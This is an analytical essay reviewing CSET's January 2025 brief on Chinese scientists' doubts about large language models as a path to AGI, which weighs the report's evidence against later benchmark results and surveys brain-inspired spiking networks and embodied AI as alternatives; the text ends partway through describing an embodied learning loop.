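# CSET's "Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models" and Alternative Paths to AGI

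## What does the report claim, and how did its authors reach it?

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, published the issue brief *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* in January 2025. In it, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue that leading Chinese AI scientists doubt that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, will produce artificial general intelligence (AGI) on their own. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. They say the Chinese state also backs other routes to AGI, including robots that learn by acting and software modelled more closely on the brain. They say American and European companies, by contrast, are relying almost entirely on LLMs.

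CSET was founded in 2019 and, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), exists to give decision-makers analysis of the security implications of new technology. Wm. C. Hannas, its lead analyst, was formerly the CIA's senior expert for open-source analysis of China, intelligence work based on published material. Huey-Meei Chang is CSET's senior specialist on Chinese science and technology, and Daniel H. Chou is a data scientist there. Maximilian Riesenhuber is a professor of neuroscience at Georgetown whose research includes how knowledge of the brain could improve AI.

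The authors know a Chinese-language literature that few English-speaking AI researchers read, but their neuroscientist, Riesenhuber, has taken a side in the dispute. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, December 2025), a follow-up, quotes his objection that the words in an LLM have no grounding in experience of the real world. Helen Toner, who became CSET's interim executive director later in 2025, was the report's "red teamer", the colleague who criticizes a draft before publication.

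### How developers train an LLM

To train a large language model, developers split terabytes of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model is a neural network, usually a transformer, a design that Google engineers proposed in 2017, and it contains billions to trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then checks which token came next and computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to that token. For example, if the text is "the cat sat on the" and the next word is "mat", the penalty is about 1.39 if the network gave "mat" a probability of 0.25, and about 0.69 if it gave 0.5. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how much each parameter contributed to the penalty, and the program adjusts them all slightly to reduce it.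 After trillions of tokens, the network has learned many regularities of language and of the subjects the text describes. Developers usually train it further, for example by having people rate its answers and rewarding the kinds the raters prefer.

Hannas and colleagues describe this philosophy with a Chinese phrase, "big data, small task", meaning that a model repeats one simple exercise over an enormous body of text. They contrast it with older systems for jobs such as recognising faces, which could work with less data because their designers fitted the architecture to the problem. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), is the bluntest critic in the report. In *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025), a Chinese state media interview that CSET translated, he calls for the reverse, "small data, big tasks". The phrase "big data, small task" fits the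 first stage of training better than the later ones, where the tasks can be quite large.

### GAI, AGI and the Chinese term

The report uses "general artificial intelligence" (GAI) instead of AGI. Its authors argue that AGI has become associated with emotion, consciousness and other features of biological minds that a general AI may not need. They had made this case at length in *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022), where they praised the word order of the Chinese term, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). The term puts "general" before "artificial intelligence", so it doesn't assert a human-style "general intelligence".

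The term has no single English translation, which makes Chinese policy harder to interpret. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, notes that translators render it as "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on context. The first suggests a machine equal to a person, while the last could describe any versatile chatbot. Heide also cites a definition from the state-run *Economic Daily*, a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", but this doesn't settle which meaning is intended. CSET's translators chose "general purpose AI" for the Zhu interview, reasoning that Chinese writers usually mean broadly capable AI and not something that resembles human cognition.

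Hannas and Chang have since given Kuo of *The Diplomat* a rather different account. They said that their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and finds the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. They also said that Pei Wang, a colleague of the AGI proponent Ben Goertzel, proposed the Chinese term for the same concept that Goertzel popularised in English. Usage may also have changed. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian argues that in 2017 one could safely read the term in Beijing's documents as general-purpose AI, but that the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 lists it separately from "general-purpose large models", which makes that weaker reading hard to defend.

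The choice between "GAI" and "AGI" makes little difference to the January 2025 report's argument. Hannas and colleagues define GAI as AI that can match or outdo people in most kinds of mental work, from planning and reasoning to creativity, which is what most people mean by AGI. They had gone back to "AGI" by the December follow-up.

### The thesis

The report examines Chinese scientists' objections to LLMs as a path to AGI and what China is doing about the shortcomings they allege. Its thesis is that China builds LLMs on a large scale but also funds alternatives, as an investor holds a diversified portfolio. It describes the West as a "monoculture" in which commercial enthusiasm for LLMs has crowded out all other approaches. If LLMs stall short of AGI, it argues, Western developers may have nothing to fall back on, and China may reach AGI first.

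The authors use solar power as their model for how this could go. Early this century, the Chinese government decided to lead the world in solar panels and invested accordingly, and China now makes at least 75% of them. The comparison is loose, because solar panels already worked when China scaled up their manufacture, whereas nobody yet knows which of the alternative routes to AGI works, if any does.

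The idea that China is pursuing several paths to AGI at once was well established in the authors' earlier work before anyone collected the evidence on LLMs. CSET's *China AI-Brain Research* described a Chinese effort to merge AI with neuroscience in September 2020, and Hannas and Chang (2021), in *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project*, presented the modelling of human cognition as China's plan for a "first-mover advantage". The 2022 report profiled work at some 30 Chinese organisations, and in July 2023 CSET published the team's survey of 850 papers on what they judged to be precursors of AGI. In January 2025, "Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models" added a motive, which is that Chinese scientists look elsewhere partly because they think LLMs fall short. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), in *Wuhan's AI Development*, and then the study of embodied AI followed.

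### The evidence

Most of the evidence for that motive is public statements. The report quotes or summarises what ten senior scientists, nearly all of them heads or founders of institutes, said in speeches, interviews and articles. Their views differ. Zhu thinks that enlarging existing models cannot lead to AGI, while Tang Jie, who founded the LLM company Zhipu, thinks scaling still has a long way to go but doubts that it will be enough. The report gives no rule for choosing these ten and no count of prominent scientists who disagree with them.

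The report also words its finding inconsistently. In one place the finding is scepticism that LLMs can lead to AGI "by themselves", which many people who build LLMs could accept. In another it is the "non-viability" of LLMs as a path to AGI, a stronger claim that Tang, for one, does not make.

The report next cites a Beijing city plan from May 2023, an April 2024 plan from the city's Haidian District, and remarks by Wu Zhaohui, a senior science official, in which he called for several paths to AGI. These government sources show that officials have endorsed alternatives in writing, though four of the five relevant items in the Beijing plan concern large models.

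The authors searched CSET's merged corpus, which combines Web of Science, OpenAlex and other collections. They looked for papers from 2021 or later that had mainly Chinese authors and matched both an LLM keyword and an AGI keyword, and found about 35. A web search, mostly of Chinese institutes' own sites, added another 43. The lead analyst rejected 15 of the 78 as off topic. A subject-matter expert reviewed the remaining 63 and highlighted 24 as examples of research on LLM problems that stand in the way of generality. The report does not describe the other 39. They may be unremarkable, but if they are optimistic about LLMs, that would matter to the report's argument.

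What are the 24 about? Sorted by title alone, they fall into three groups of eight.

- **Improving, extending or applying LLMs.** Ding Ning and colleagues wrote on cheaper fine-tuning, Cheng Daixuan and colleagues on adapting models to specialist domains, Jin Feihu and Zhang Jiajun on learning from few examples, Zou Xu and colleagues on controlling generated text, and Ni Bolin and colleagues on extending language-image models to video. Dong Qingxiu and colleagues surveyed learning from examples in the prompt, and Li Yuanchun and colleagues surveyed personal LLM agents. Cheng Bing's article credits LLMs with opening a huge new space for research in economics and other social sciences.
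- **Diagnosing faults.** Xu Fangzhi and colleagues ask whether LLMs are really good logical reasoners, Tang Xiaojuan and colleagues whether they reason with symbols or only with meanings, and Li Jiaqi and colleagues whether they understand long texts. Zhang Yue and colleagues surveyed hallucination, the confident production of false statements. Ma Yuxi and Zhu Songchun list "missing pieces" on the way to AGI. Cao Boxi and colleagues examine the risks of probing models with prompts, Li Hengli and colleagues offer a dataset for reasoning about what speakers mean, and Wang Junqi and colleagues compare human and AI social intelligence.
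- **Building something else.** Shen Guobin and Zeng Yi, and Zhao Zhuoya and Zeng Yi, work on spiking neural networks, whose units send timed pulses as neurons do. Zhang Tielin and Xu Bo propose a brain-inspired remedy for networks that forget old skills when they learn new ones. Huang Jiangyong and colleagues present an embodied agent, Xu Zhihao and colleagues a chip that computes with light, Yuan Luyao and Zhu Songchun a theory of learning through communication, and Zhang Chi and colleagues a way of learning concepts from a few examples. Peng Yujia and Zhu Songchun propose a test for AGI set in physical and social environments.

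Some of these placements are arguable. The last item, for instance, is an exam, not a machine. But moving two or three papers would not change the overall result much. About a third of the corpus comes from people trying to get more out of LLMs, which suggests that they have not given up on the technology. Researchers can also write about hallucination without thinking the problem is unsolvable.

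Hannas and colleagues point out that several of the scientists they quote also wrote some of the papers, "adding authenticity to their declarations". Eleven of the 24 papers, as listed, have a quoted scientist as an author, and six of those eleven are Zhu's. This is good evidence that Zhu's statements are sincere. It is weaker evidence for Tang and for Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, because Tang's paper is the one on controlling generated text and Zhang's is the survey of LLM agents. The papers are also not an independent check on the quotations, since many of them come from the same people.

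Beijing institutions also account for 57 of the 75 Chinese affiliations in the 24 papers (76%), including 18 for Peking University, 11 for Tsinghua University and 10 for BIGAI. The authors say their 2023 survey showed much the same, with Beijing institutes on 70% of papers. That figure is the sum of five institutions' paper counts divided by 850. A paper with authors at two of the five is counted twice, so the true share for those five is probably lower. The 2025 papers come mostly from a few neighbouring institutions, including BIGAI, which Zhu founded on the premise that LLMs are a dead end.

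### How far the evidence reaches

The report gives good examples of influential Chinese scientists who doubt LLMs, some of whom have official support for trying something else. These examples are enough to support the report's most careful claim, which is only that "an influential part of China's AI community" shares the misgivings of Western critics.

The report cannot show how common the doubts are, because hand-picked quotations and papers cannot yield a percentage. It also has no budget figures showing how much money goes to brain-inspired or embodied AI and how much to LLMs, so it does not rule out that 95% of the money goes to one approach, which would not be very diversified. The authors were more explicit about such limits in 2023, when CSET warned that the choice of papers rested on expert opinion "that cannot be reproduced externally" and that China's investment had yet to be compared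 with efforts elsewhere. The 2025 report does not list such caveats.

The contrast with the West is the weakest part. The report supports it with venture capital figures, complaints that commercial interests crowd out academic research, and a remark by the AI researcher François Chollet that LLMs have "sucked the oxygen out of the room". It does not search American papers the way it searched Chinese ones. A similar search, together with quotations from ten eminent American sceptics, would very likely have shown that an influential part of the American AI community doubts LLMs too. The report's opening section already includes Chollet, Goertzel and the psychologist Gary Marcus among its critics. The report also says that the Chinese criticisms resemble those of international experts, since both groups face the same problems and talk to each other regularly. The Chinese state's willingness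 to fund the alternatives might still set China apart, but budget figures are needed to judge that.

The report ends by recommending that the United States replace the LLM monoculture with government and institutional support for several approaches to AGI, and that it monitor Chinese technical work through open sources. The first recommendation does not depend much on China, since if nobody knows which path leads to AGI, there is a case for anyone who wants to get there to fund more than one. The second is not new, as the authors had already proposed a monitoring system in 2022. In the December 2025 follow-up, Hannas and colleagues repeat both recommendations and add that the United States and its allies should benchmark China's claims, which would supply some of the evidence that this report lacks.

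## What do the Chinese scientists object to, and have the objections held up?

Hannas and colleagues quote ten scientists, who disagree about how much is wrong with LLMs. Four reject LLMs as a route to AGI. Zhu Songchun compares China's LLM achievements to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is the moon. Li Wu, who directs a neuroscience laboratory at Beijing Normal University, says that going from billions of parameters to hundreds of billions will not produce true intelligence. Shen Xiangyang, a former Microsoft executive, endorses a view he attributes to Gary Marcus, that ChatGPT's technical approach won't lead to real intelligence however far it develops. Zeng Yi, who builds spiking neural networks at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation (CASIA), believes AGI requires AI that mirrors the human brain and the workings of evolution. The article the report cites for Zeng's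 view dates from October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so he was describing his own research programme rather than reacting to the success of LLMs.

Five others think LLMs are useful but incomplete. Tang Jie of Zhipu and Huang Tiejun, founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, both expect scaling to continue. Tang also wants models "embodied in the world" and thinks the brain may offer hints, while Huang says AGI needs live input from several senses as well as previously collected data. Zhang Yaqin would combine LLMs with explicit knowledge, such as physical laws and databases of facts. CASIA director Xu Bo and neuroscientist Pu Muming wrote in 2023 that contact with an environment would help LLMs grow toward AGI, and that learning rules closer to the brain's might improve or replace backpropagation.

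Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, lists four faults in LLMs: they use too much data and computing power, forget old material when they learn new material, reason poorly, and can't detect their own errors or identify the causes. Listing these faults doesn't imply that they can't be fixed. So six of the ten have said nothing that rules out an AGI with an LLM at its centre.

### Reasoning

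The objection about reasoning is that a network can often predict the next word from associations between words, without following any logic. Its answers will then look reasoned when a problem resembles the training text and go wrong when it doesn't. An AGI has to handle unfamiliar problems, so an LLM can't become one unless better prediction turns into reasoning. Hannas and colleagues see no theoretical basis for expecting that. They accept that models do better when they write out intermediate steps, but say this does not supply the missing "reasoning engine".

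Tang Xiaojuan (not Tang Jie), Zheng and colleagues, including Zhu, tested the idea directly in *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (2023). They used artificial family trees, each with 26 people and about 35 basic facts, plus rules such as "if x is the sister of y, and y is the mother of z, then x is the aunt of z". In a second version, they replaced the names of the relations with symbols like "r1" and "r2", so that the logic stayed the same but a model could no longer draw on what it had read about family relations.

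The models had three tasks. In deduction they judged whether a statement followed from the facts and rules. In induction they wrote the rule that a set of facts obeyed, and in abduction they picked out the facts and the rule that explained an observation. GPT-4, then the best model, scored as follows, in per cent:

| Task | Ordinary words | Symbols | Random guessing | Logic program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
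| Deduction | 91.1 | 67.6 | 50.1 | 100 |
| Induction | 53.9 | 8.9 | 3.6 | 57.1 |
| Abduction | 69.2 | 44.2 | not given | 100 |

The drop is large in every row. GPT-4 still got about 90% of the deductions right when the researchers kept the ordinary words but left out the rules, so even when it was given the rules, it was probably recalling what an aunt is rather than applying them. On a different set of problems, with odd sentences such as "The squirrel needs the dog", replacing names with symbols made almost no difference to ChatGPT. This fits the same explanation, since general knowledge was no help with those problems. However, the main results have no human comparison, and people also find logic harder when the content is unfamiliar. GPT-4 also did clearly better than chance at deduction with symbols, so it had some ability to reason without the words.

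The paper was reasonable as a description of GPT-4 but has not held up well as a prediction about LLMs. Neither has the report's evidence from ARC, a set of puzzles by François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In an endnote, Hannas and colleagues give the best AI systems about 30% and people 80%. Both numbers were too low. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the contest that grew out of the puzzles, is a more careful source on human performance and reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles. OpenAI had announced in December 2024, a month before CSET published, that its o3 model scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power.

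OpenAI achieved this with reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, an LLM writes a long attempt at a problem, a program checks the final answer, and the algorithm makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. The trained model then works through new problems at length before answering.

ARC's organisers have since moved on to harder tests. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. In May 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Later that year GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with OpenAI's software for managing the model's memory, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With that software, it needed fewer actions than the median human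 player on 96% of levels.

Astra's notes from these games are relevant to the 2023 experiment. The model invented a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "9−=(39,4)" for the position of a control, and used it to track objects and plan several moves ahead. It is hard to call an LLM a semantic reasoner "rather than" a symbolic one when it invents its own symbols and reasons with them correctly.

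AI has improved just as much at mathematics. Ma, Zhang and Zhu (2023) showed in *Brain in a Vat* that GPT-4's proof for a problem from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, was worthless even though its final answer was right. Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that by June 2026 the best model was solving six or seven of ten research-level problems. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) cite two more advances from 2026 in *Humanity’s First Exam*. One is formally verified, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The other is a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a central conjecture about prime numbers, in the proof-checking language Lean.

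These results are very hard to explain as pattern matching on familiar text. A model can't have memorised new progress on an open problem such as Navier–Stokes, and a proof checker rejects arguments that merely sound plausible. Zhu's claim that LLMs lack mathematical reasoning is no longer true. They may still reason differently from people, but most people, and CSET, define AGI by what a system can do.

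### Hallucination and reliability

The objection about hallucination concerns how neural networks work. A network handles new questions by filling in the gaps between its training examples. It does not store facts separately from guesses, so true and false sentences come out of the same process and read equally well. Developers can't just remove the gap-filling, because it also makes the model useful on new questions. Hannas and colleagues conclude that attempts to fix hallucination are like playing "whack-a-mole".

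I think the premises are mostly right, but they only show that the error rate won't reach zero. They don't rule out a rate low enough for the model to count as generally intelligent, since people also misremember things with confidence. The relevant measure is therefore how often the models go wrong.

Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, did this for easy tasks. Their test has 544 questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistently correct answers over repeated tries and across the variants, those five averaged 85.8%, and the scores of some smaller models fell sharply.

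Random errors alone would explain much of that drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time. The test is also harsher than a random sample of easy questions, because the researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once. It counts all mistakes, not just invented facts. Still, failing one in seven families of trivial questions is a real problem for anyone who wants to leave a model to work unsupervised, and it is odd for models that can do research-level mathematics.

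Zheng's complaint that models don't know when they are wrong has held up better than most, at least for images. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models saw examples of a type of visual question and predicted how many of 100 new ones they would get right. When two types were compared, the predictions identified the one the model was worse at in only 52% of cases, which is about chance. With other examples, the figure rose to between 58% and 68%. The average performance of other models identified the weaker type in 94% of cases. Knowing which types of question it is bad at is slightly different from spotting a particular wrong answer, but a model that can't do the former is unlikely to spot its errors reliably.

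### Grounding

Ma and colleagues, who worked at Zhu's institute BIGAI, took their title from a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which a brain sits in a vat of nutrients while a computer feeds it signals that imitate a normal life. Putnam argued that when such a brain uses the word "vat", the word does not refer to real vats, because the brain has never had contact with one. Ma and colleagues apply this to LLMs. They argue that words get their meaning from a connection to things in the world, and that an LLM learns only how words relate to other words. They conclude that the words have no meaning for the LLM, and that any meaning in its output comes from the human reader.

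Ma and colleagues' own experiment offers only slight evidence. They had two GPT-4 sessions talk to each other, starting with "It is hot today". After a few exchanges about sunscreen and ice cream, the sessions produced only repeated thanks, which Ma and colleagues took as a sign that the models were cycling through symbols with no grounding. But developers also train chatbots to be polite, and two polite strangers with nothing to discuss might also keep thanking each other.

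The rest of the paper's case against LLMs reviews other people's tests, including one in which GPT-4 scored 11.9% on ARC. It sometimes overstates their results. Ma and colleagues say that performance in Tang Xiaojuan's symbol experiment fell close to chance. ChatGPT's did, but the table they reprint shows that GPT-4 scored 68% to 71% on deduction, where guessing would score 50%.

Read strictly, the grounding argument can't be refuted by any LLM's success, since the model could have succeeded by using symbols that mean nothing to it. The argument is useful when it makes a prediction, and the natural one is that LLMs will do badly where words have to match things. Today's models do take in images, which the CSET report dismisses in an endnote as a change of input that adds no intelligence, but vision is their weakest area. In Kelly and colleagues' test, 73% of the wrong answers were failures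 of visual perception, and more time to reason helped far less with vision than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports a similar result from 2,876 questions about images. Before GPT-6 Astra was added to the comparison, all eight models failed 461 of the questions on all three attempts. Accuracy on counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%.

This supports Huang and Zhang Yaqin, who said that LLMs do not truly understand the physical world. It doesn't prove the philosophical claim, because a person with bad eyesight still knows what a mug is. Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against their view, since it worked out the mechanics of unfamiliar environments by acting in them, much as Ma and colleagues say an intelligent agent must. But those environments are tidy grids with fixed rules. ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI, partly because the games lack the complexity of the real world.

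### Forgetting and cost

A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same parameters, so training it on something new may damage what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Zheng and others see it as a basic flaw, since an AGI would presumably have to keep learning as people do.

Tang Xiaojuan and colleagues tested a small LLM, Meta's LLaMA-7B, by teaching it 1,258 invented family facts and then changing some of them. Each answer earned 1 point if the model ranked the correct name first among all the candidates, 0.5 if second, 0.33 if third, and so on. The model averaged 51% of the possible score on the changed facts with ordinary words and 41% with symbols. An ordinary database scored 100% and took 19 seconds per thousand facts, while the LLM took over 41 minutes.

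Developers mostly get round this by putting new information into the prompt or letting the model search for it, which leaves the parameters unchanged. Tang Jie now thinks these methods can achieve a lot. Wallstreetcn's *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026) reproduces his letter to staff of 11 July 2026, which says that memory, continual learning and self-judgment, once thought to need a new paradigm, are gradually being solved. He argues that long prompts and document search come close to memory, and that frequent new versions of a model come close to continual learning. The második claim is overstated, because a company that releases a better model every two months is itself learning, but the model a person is using still won't retain what it worked out today unless another program records it.

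LLMs are expensive, as the critics say, but this only counts against them as a path to AGI if AGI has to be cheap. ARC Prize's definition of AGI includes a similar requirement, that a system learn any skill a human can "as efficiently as a human can". Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for the whole set of games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game, mostly for their time. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. But Astra needed about half as many actions per level as the median person. An LLM can now learn a new game from very little experience, but only after training on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes.

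### Does "by themselves" save the critics?

The report's more careful claim is that LLMs will not lead to AGI "by themselves", and whether that was right depends on what counts as an LLM. If the term means a network that has only learned to predict text, the critics have a good case. Such models, without the extra reasoning step, still did poorly on the original ARC puzzles in March 2026. Even Zhu and Li Wu were not wrong if read literally, because they were talking about adding parameters, and o3's large improvement on ARC came from a different kind of training.

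But they doubted scale because they thought LLMs lacked something essential, and they were wrong about reasoning. OpenAI trained an LLM further by reinforcement learning and let it work for longer, without adding a separate reasoning engine, and the model gained the ability that Hannas and colleagues said had no theoretical basis.

The objections of those who wanted to supplement LLMs have held up better, partly by luck. Ma and colleagues had argued that knowledge takes repeated trial and error as well as passive reading, and Huang had linked reinforcement learning, which is a form of trial and error, to his "embodied" path. But the trials that produced these advances were largely in mathematics and code, and involved no robot body, spiking neurons or replacement for backpropagation. The critics were right that reading wasn't enough, but they mostly proposed the wrong supplement for reasoning.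 Their proposals may still prove right for vision and physical skill.

Tools also make the results harder to interpret. OpenAI's memory software, which preserves Astra's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, raised Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 score from 62.7% to 99.9%. With the model's reasoning effort set to "none", the same software raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Astra therefore needed the software to reach the higher scores. But the software has no built-in knowledge of how to play the games, and it would be odd to credit the result to an alternative to LLMs.

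Tang Jie's position has shifted over 2026. According to Sina's *智谱首席科学家唐杰:将推进多模态感统技术 助力AI具身智能落地物理场景* (2026), he called for "two-way scaling" at a forum at Tsinghua, apparently on 10 January. He meant that researchers should push known methods to their limits while also looking for new paradigms, and he still wanted AI to enter the physical world. According to Caixin Global's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026), Zhipu thought that month that chat was reaching its limits and that the future lay in combining text with other kinds of input. The July letter is much more bullish. It names four areas for investment: tasks that last weeks or years, teams of autonomous agents, models that train themselves, and safety. Embodiment is not one of them, although Tang promises a new memory architecture.

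Tang has an obvious interest in optimism. Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by June the company was worth more than a trillion Hong Kong dollars. Zhu, who has a rival programme but no LLM company to promote, was still calling for "small data, big tasks" in his 2025 interview. Tang's definition of AGI is also very demanding. In the letter he defines it as the sum of all human intelligence, able to produce original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity, so a machine that only equalled any one person would not qualify.

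## What are the alternatives, and how far have they come?

The critics propose three main alternatives. Brain-inspired AI changes a network's neurons or the way they learn. Embodied AI gives a system a body and an environment to act in. Value-driven AI, Zhu Songchun's proposal, would set its own tasks. These approaches overlap, since Zhu also wants his systems to have bodies, and a robot could in principle run on brain-inspired spiking neurons.

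### Brain-inspired AI

A unit in an ordinary neural network passes on a number, such as 0.37, every time the network runs. A spiking neuron instead builds up a charge and sends a single pulse when the charge is high enough. The usual model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) describe in *SpikingBrain*. At each step, the neuron keeps a fraction λ of its old charge and adds the new input x:

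v(new) = λ · v(old) + x

If the charge reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the charge drops back to zero.

Suppose the neuron keeps half its charge at each step and the threshold is 1. With an input of 0.6 per step, the charge goes 0.6, 0.9, 1.05, so the neuron fires on the third step and starts again. With an input of 0.8 it fires every second step. With an input of 0.4 the charge goes 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.75 and so on towards 0.8, and the neuron never fires. Weak inputs therefore produce no spikes, and stronger ones produce more frequent spikes.

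Spikes can save energy because they simplify the arithmetic. An ordinary unit with 1,000 inputs multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results. If the inputs are spikes, the unit just adds the weights of the inputs that fired, so if a tenth of them fired, it does 100 additions and no multiplications. This only helps on neuromorphic chips, which can skip the silent inputs. The GPUs that most developers use process numbers in large regular blocks, so they gain little when scattered inputs are zero.

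Spiking networks are hard to train because backpropagation calculates how the output would change if a parameter moved slightly, and a spiking neuron's output nearly always stays the same. Charges of 0.90 and 0.91, for example, both produce no spike. Researchers get round this with surrogate gradients, which *Meta-SpikePropamine* describes. When calculating the adjustments, they replace the sudden jump at the threshold with a smooth curve. Speed remains a problem, as Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) explain in *SpikingBrain2.0*. Each charge depends on the one before, so a GPU can't calculate all the steps at once, and a single spike also carries very little information.

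Some researchers use a different learning rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a connection gets stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weaker if it fires just after. The rule needs only information available at that connection, whereas backpropagation has to carry errors back through the whole network. But two neurons can fire in the right order without doing anything useful. *Neuromodulated Synaptic Plasticity on the SpiNNaker Neuromorphic System* describes a version in which a reward signal strengthens recently active connections. It was demonstrated in a simulated classical conditioning experiment, a much simpler task than processing language.

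*A brain-inspired algorithm that mitigates catastrophic forgetting* (2023), by Zhang Tielin, Xu Bo and colleagues at CASIA, applies a related idea. Neuromodulators are brain chemicals, such as dopamine, that affect how readily connections between neurons change. The algorithm uses signals about the expected result to set simulated neuromodulator levels at selected connections, which alters how much each one strengthens or weakens during learning. The team reported less forgetting in both spiking and ordinary networks, with little computation. In December 2025, another Chinese Academy of Sciences team, working with a CASIA researcher, announced a method that replaces backpropagation with a "top-down" network for assigning credit, according to CEBSIT's *New Brain-Inspired Learning Framework* (2025).

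CASIA's large language models use neither method. Its researchers made the first SpikingBrain models, with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters, by converting Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary LLM from the Chinese company Alibaba. They also removed the leak from the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, because the leak made training slower and less stable.

SpikingBrain2.0, from April 2026, has 5 billion parameters and started as Qwen3-4B. The researchers replaced most of Qwen's attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, with cheaper designs. They then trained the new model to imitate the old one, using backpropagation. These are some of the scores that Pan and colleagues report, in per cent:

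| Test | SpikingBrain2.0 | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| Mixed reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 65.9 | 62.1 |
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 52.3 | 72.3 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 46.7 | 76.7 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 43.3 | 73.3 |

The first two rows compare base models, the third compares models trained to follow instructions, and the last two compare the best reasoning version of each. SpikingBrain2.0 kept most of Qwen's general ability but lost much of its skill at hard mathematics. Pan and colleagues attribute that loss to a lack of hard enough training problems. Qwen3-4B is a small model, far weaker than the best LLMs.

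These scores seem to come from the model running at full precision, without spikes. In a separate comparison on eight tests, Pan and colleagues rounded the model's internal values to 8-bit integers, which a chip can expand into spikes, and the average score fell only from 63.9% to 63.5%. So the spikes do little harm, but they don't make the model more capable. The model's most impressive speed result was that it began answering a prompt of 4 million tokens in a tenth of the time Qwen took. That gain came from attention layers that need less computation, not from the spikes, and developers of ordinary LLMs use similar designs.

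It is unclear whether SpikingBrain2.0 saves energy. It turns each value into a sequence of seven steps, about 36% of which contain a spike, so roughly 2.5 additions per value replace one multiplication. In a simulation, a chip designed for this used 46% to 48% less power than one doing ordinary 8-bit arithmetic. However, the spiking chip handles the seven steps one after another, and the comparison does not give the time each chip needs for the same calculation. If the spiking chip is slower, it could draw less power without using less energy overall.

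Other teams' energy figures are also theoretical. In *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron*, Zhao, Omidi and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in which each neuron fires at most once per time window and the timing of the spike carries the value. It matched ordinary models on language understanding and common sense but was clearly worse at predicting text. They estimated its energy use by counting spikes. *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026) also relies on calculated energy figures and reports that its model can't yet handle long, large-scale text generation.

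*Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (Saunders, Ren and He, 2026) gives the cleanest measurement of how much spikes worsen a language model's predictions. It compares small models trained from scratch on the same data with the same amounts of compute. At the largest amount, the average loss per token (the −log p that LLM training reduces) was 2.67 for a transformer, 2.84 for RWKV, another non-spiking design, and 3.06 for a spiking version of RWKV. The spikes alone therefore raised the loss by about 0.23, which means that the spiking network typically gave the right token about 20% less probability than ordinary RWKV did. With about 33 times less compute, the spikes had raised the loss by 0.34.

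If the penalty for using spikes kept falling at the same rate, it would disappear at about a thousand times the largest training budget tested. Saunders and colleagues did not test a budget that large. The penalty for using RWKV instead of a transformer did not shrink. They also found that the share of neurons firing at a time rose toward 36% during training, which reduces the possible energy saving.

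Spiking LLMs are meant to compute more efficiently, but they would still have most of the other faults that critics find in LLMs.

### Embodied AI

An embodied system learns through a loop. Take a robot that has to put a cup on a shelf.

1. **Perceive.** Cameras and touch sensors tell the robot where the cup, the shelf and its own hand are.
2. **Predict.** A world model takes this information and a possible action, such as closing the hand gently, and estimates what would happen next. The robot can compare several grips this way without trying them.
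3. **Act.** The robot uses the grip with the best predicted result.
4. **Learn.** If the cup slips, the training program uses the difference between the prediction and the outcome to correct the world model. It can also make the robot less likely to choose that grip again.

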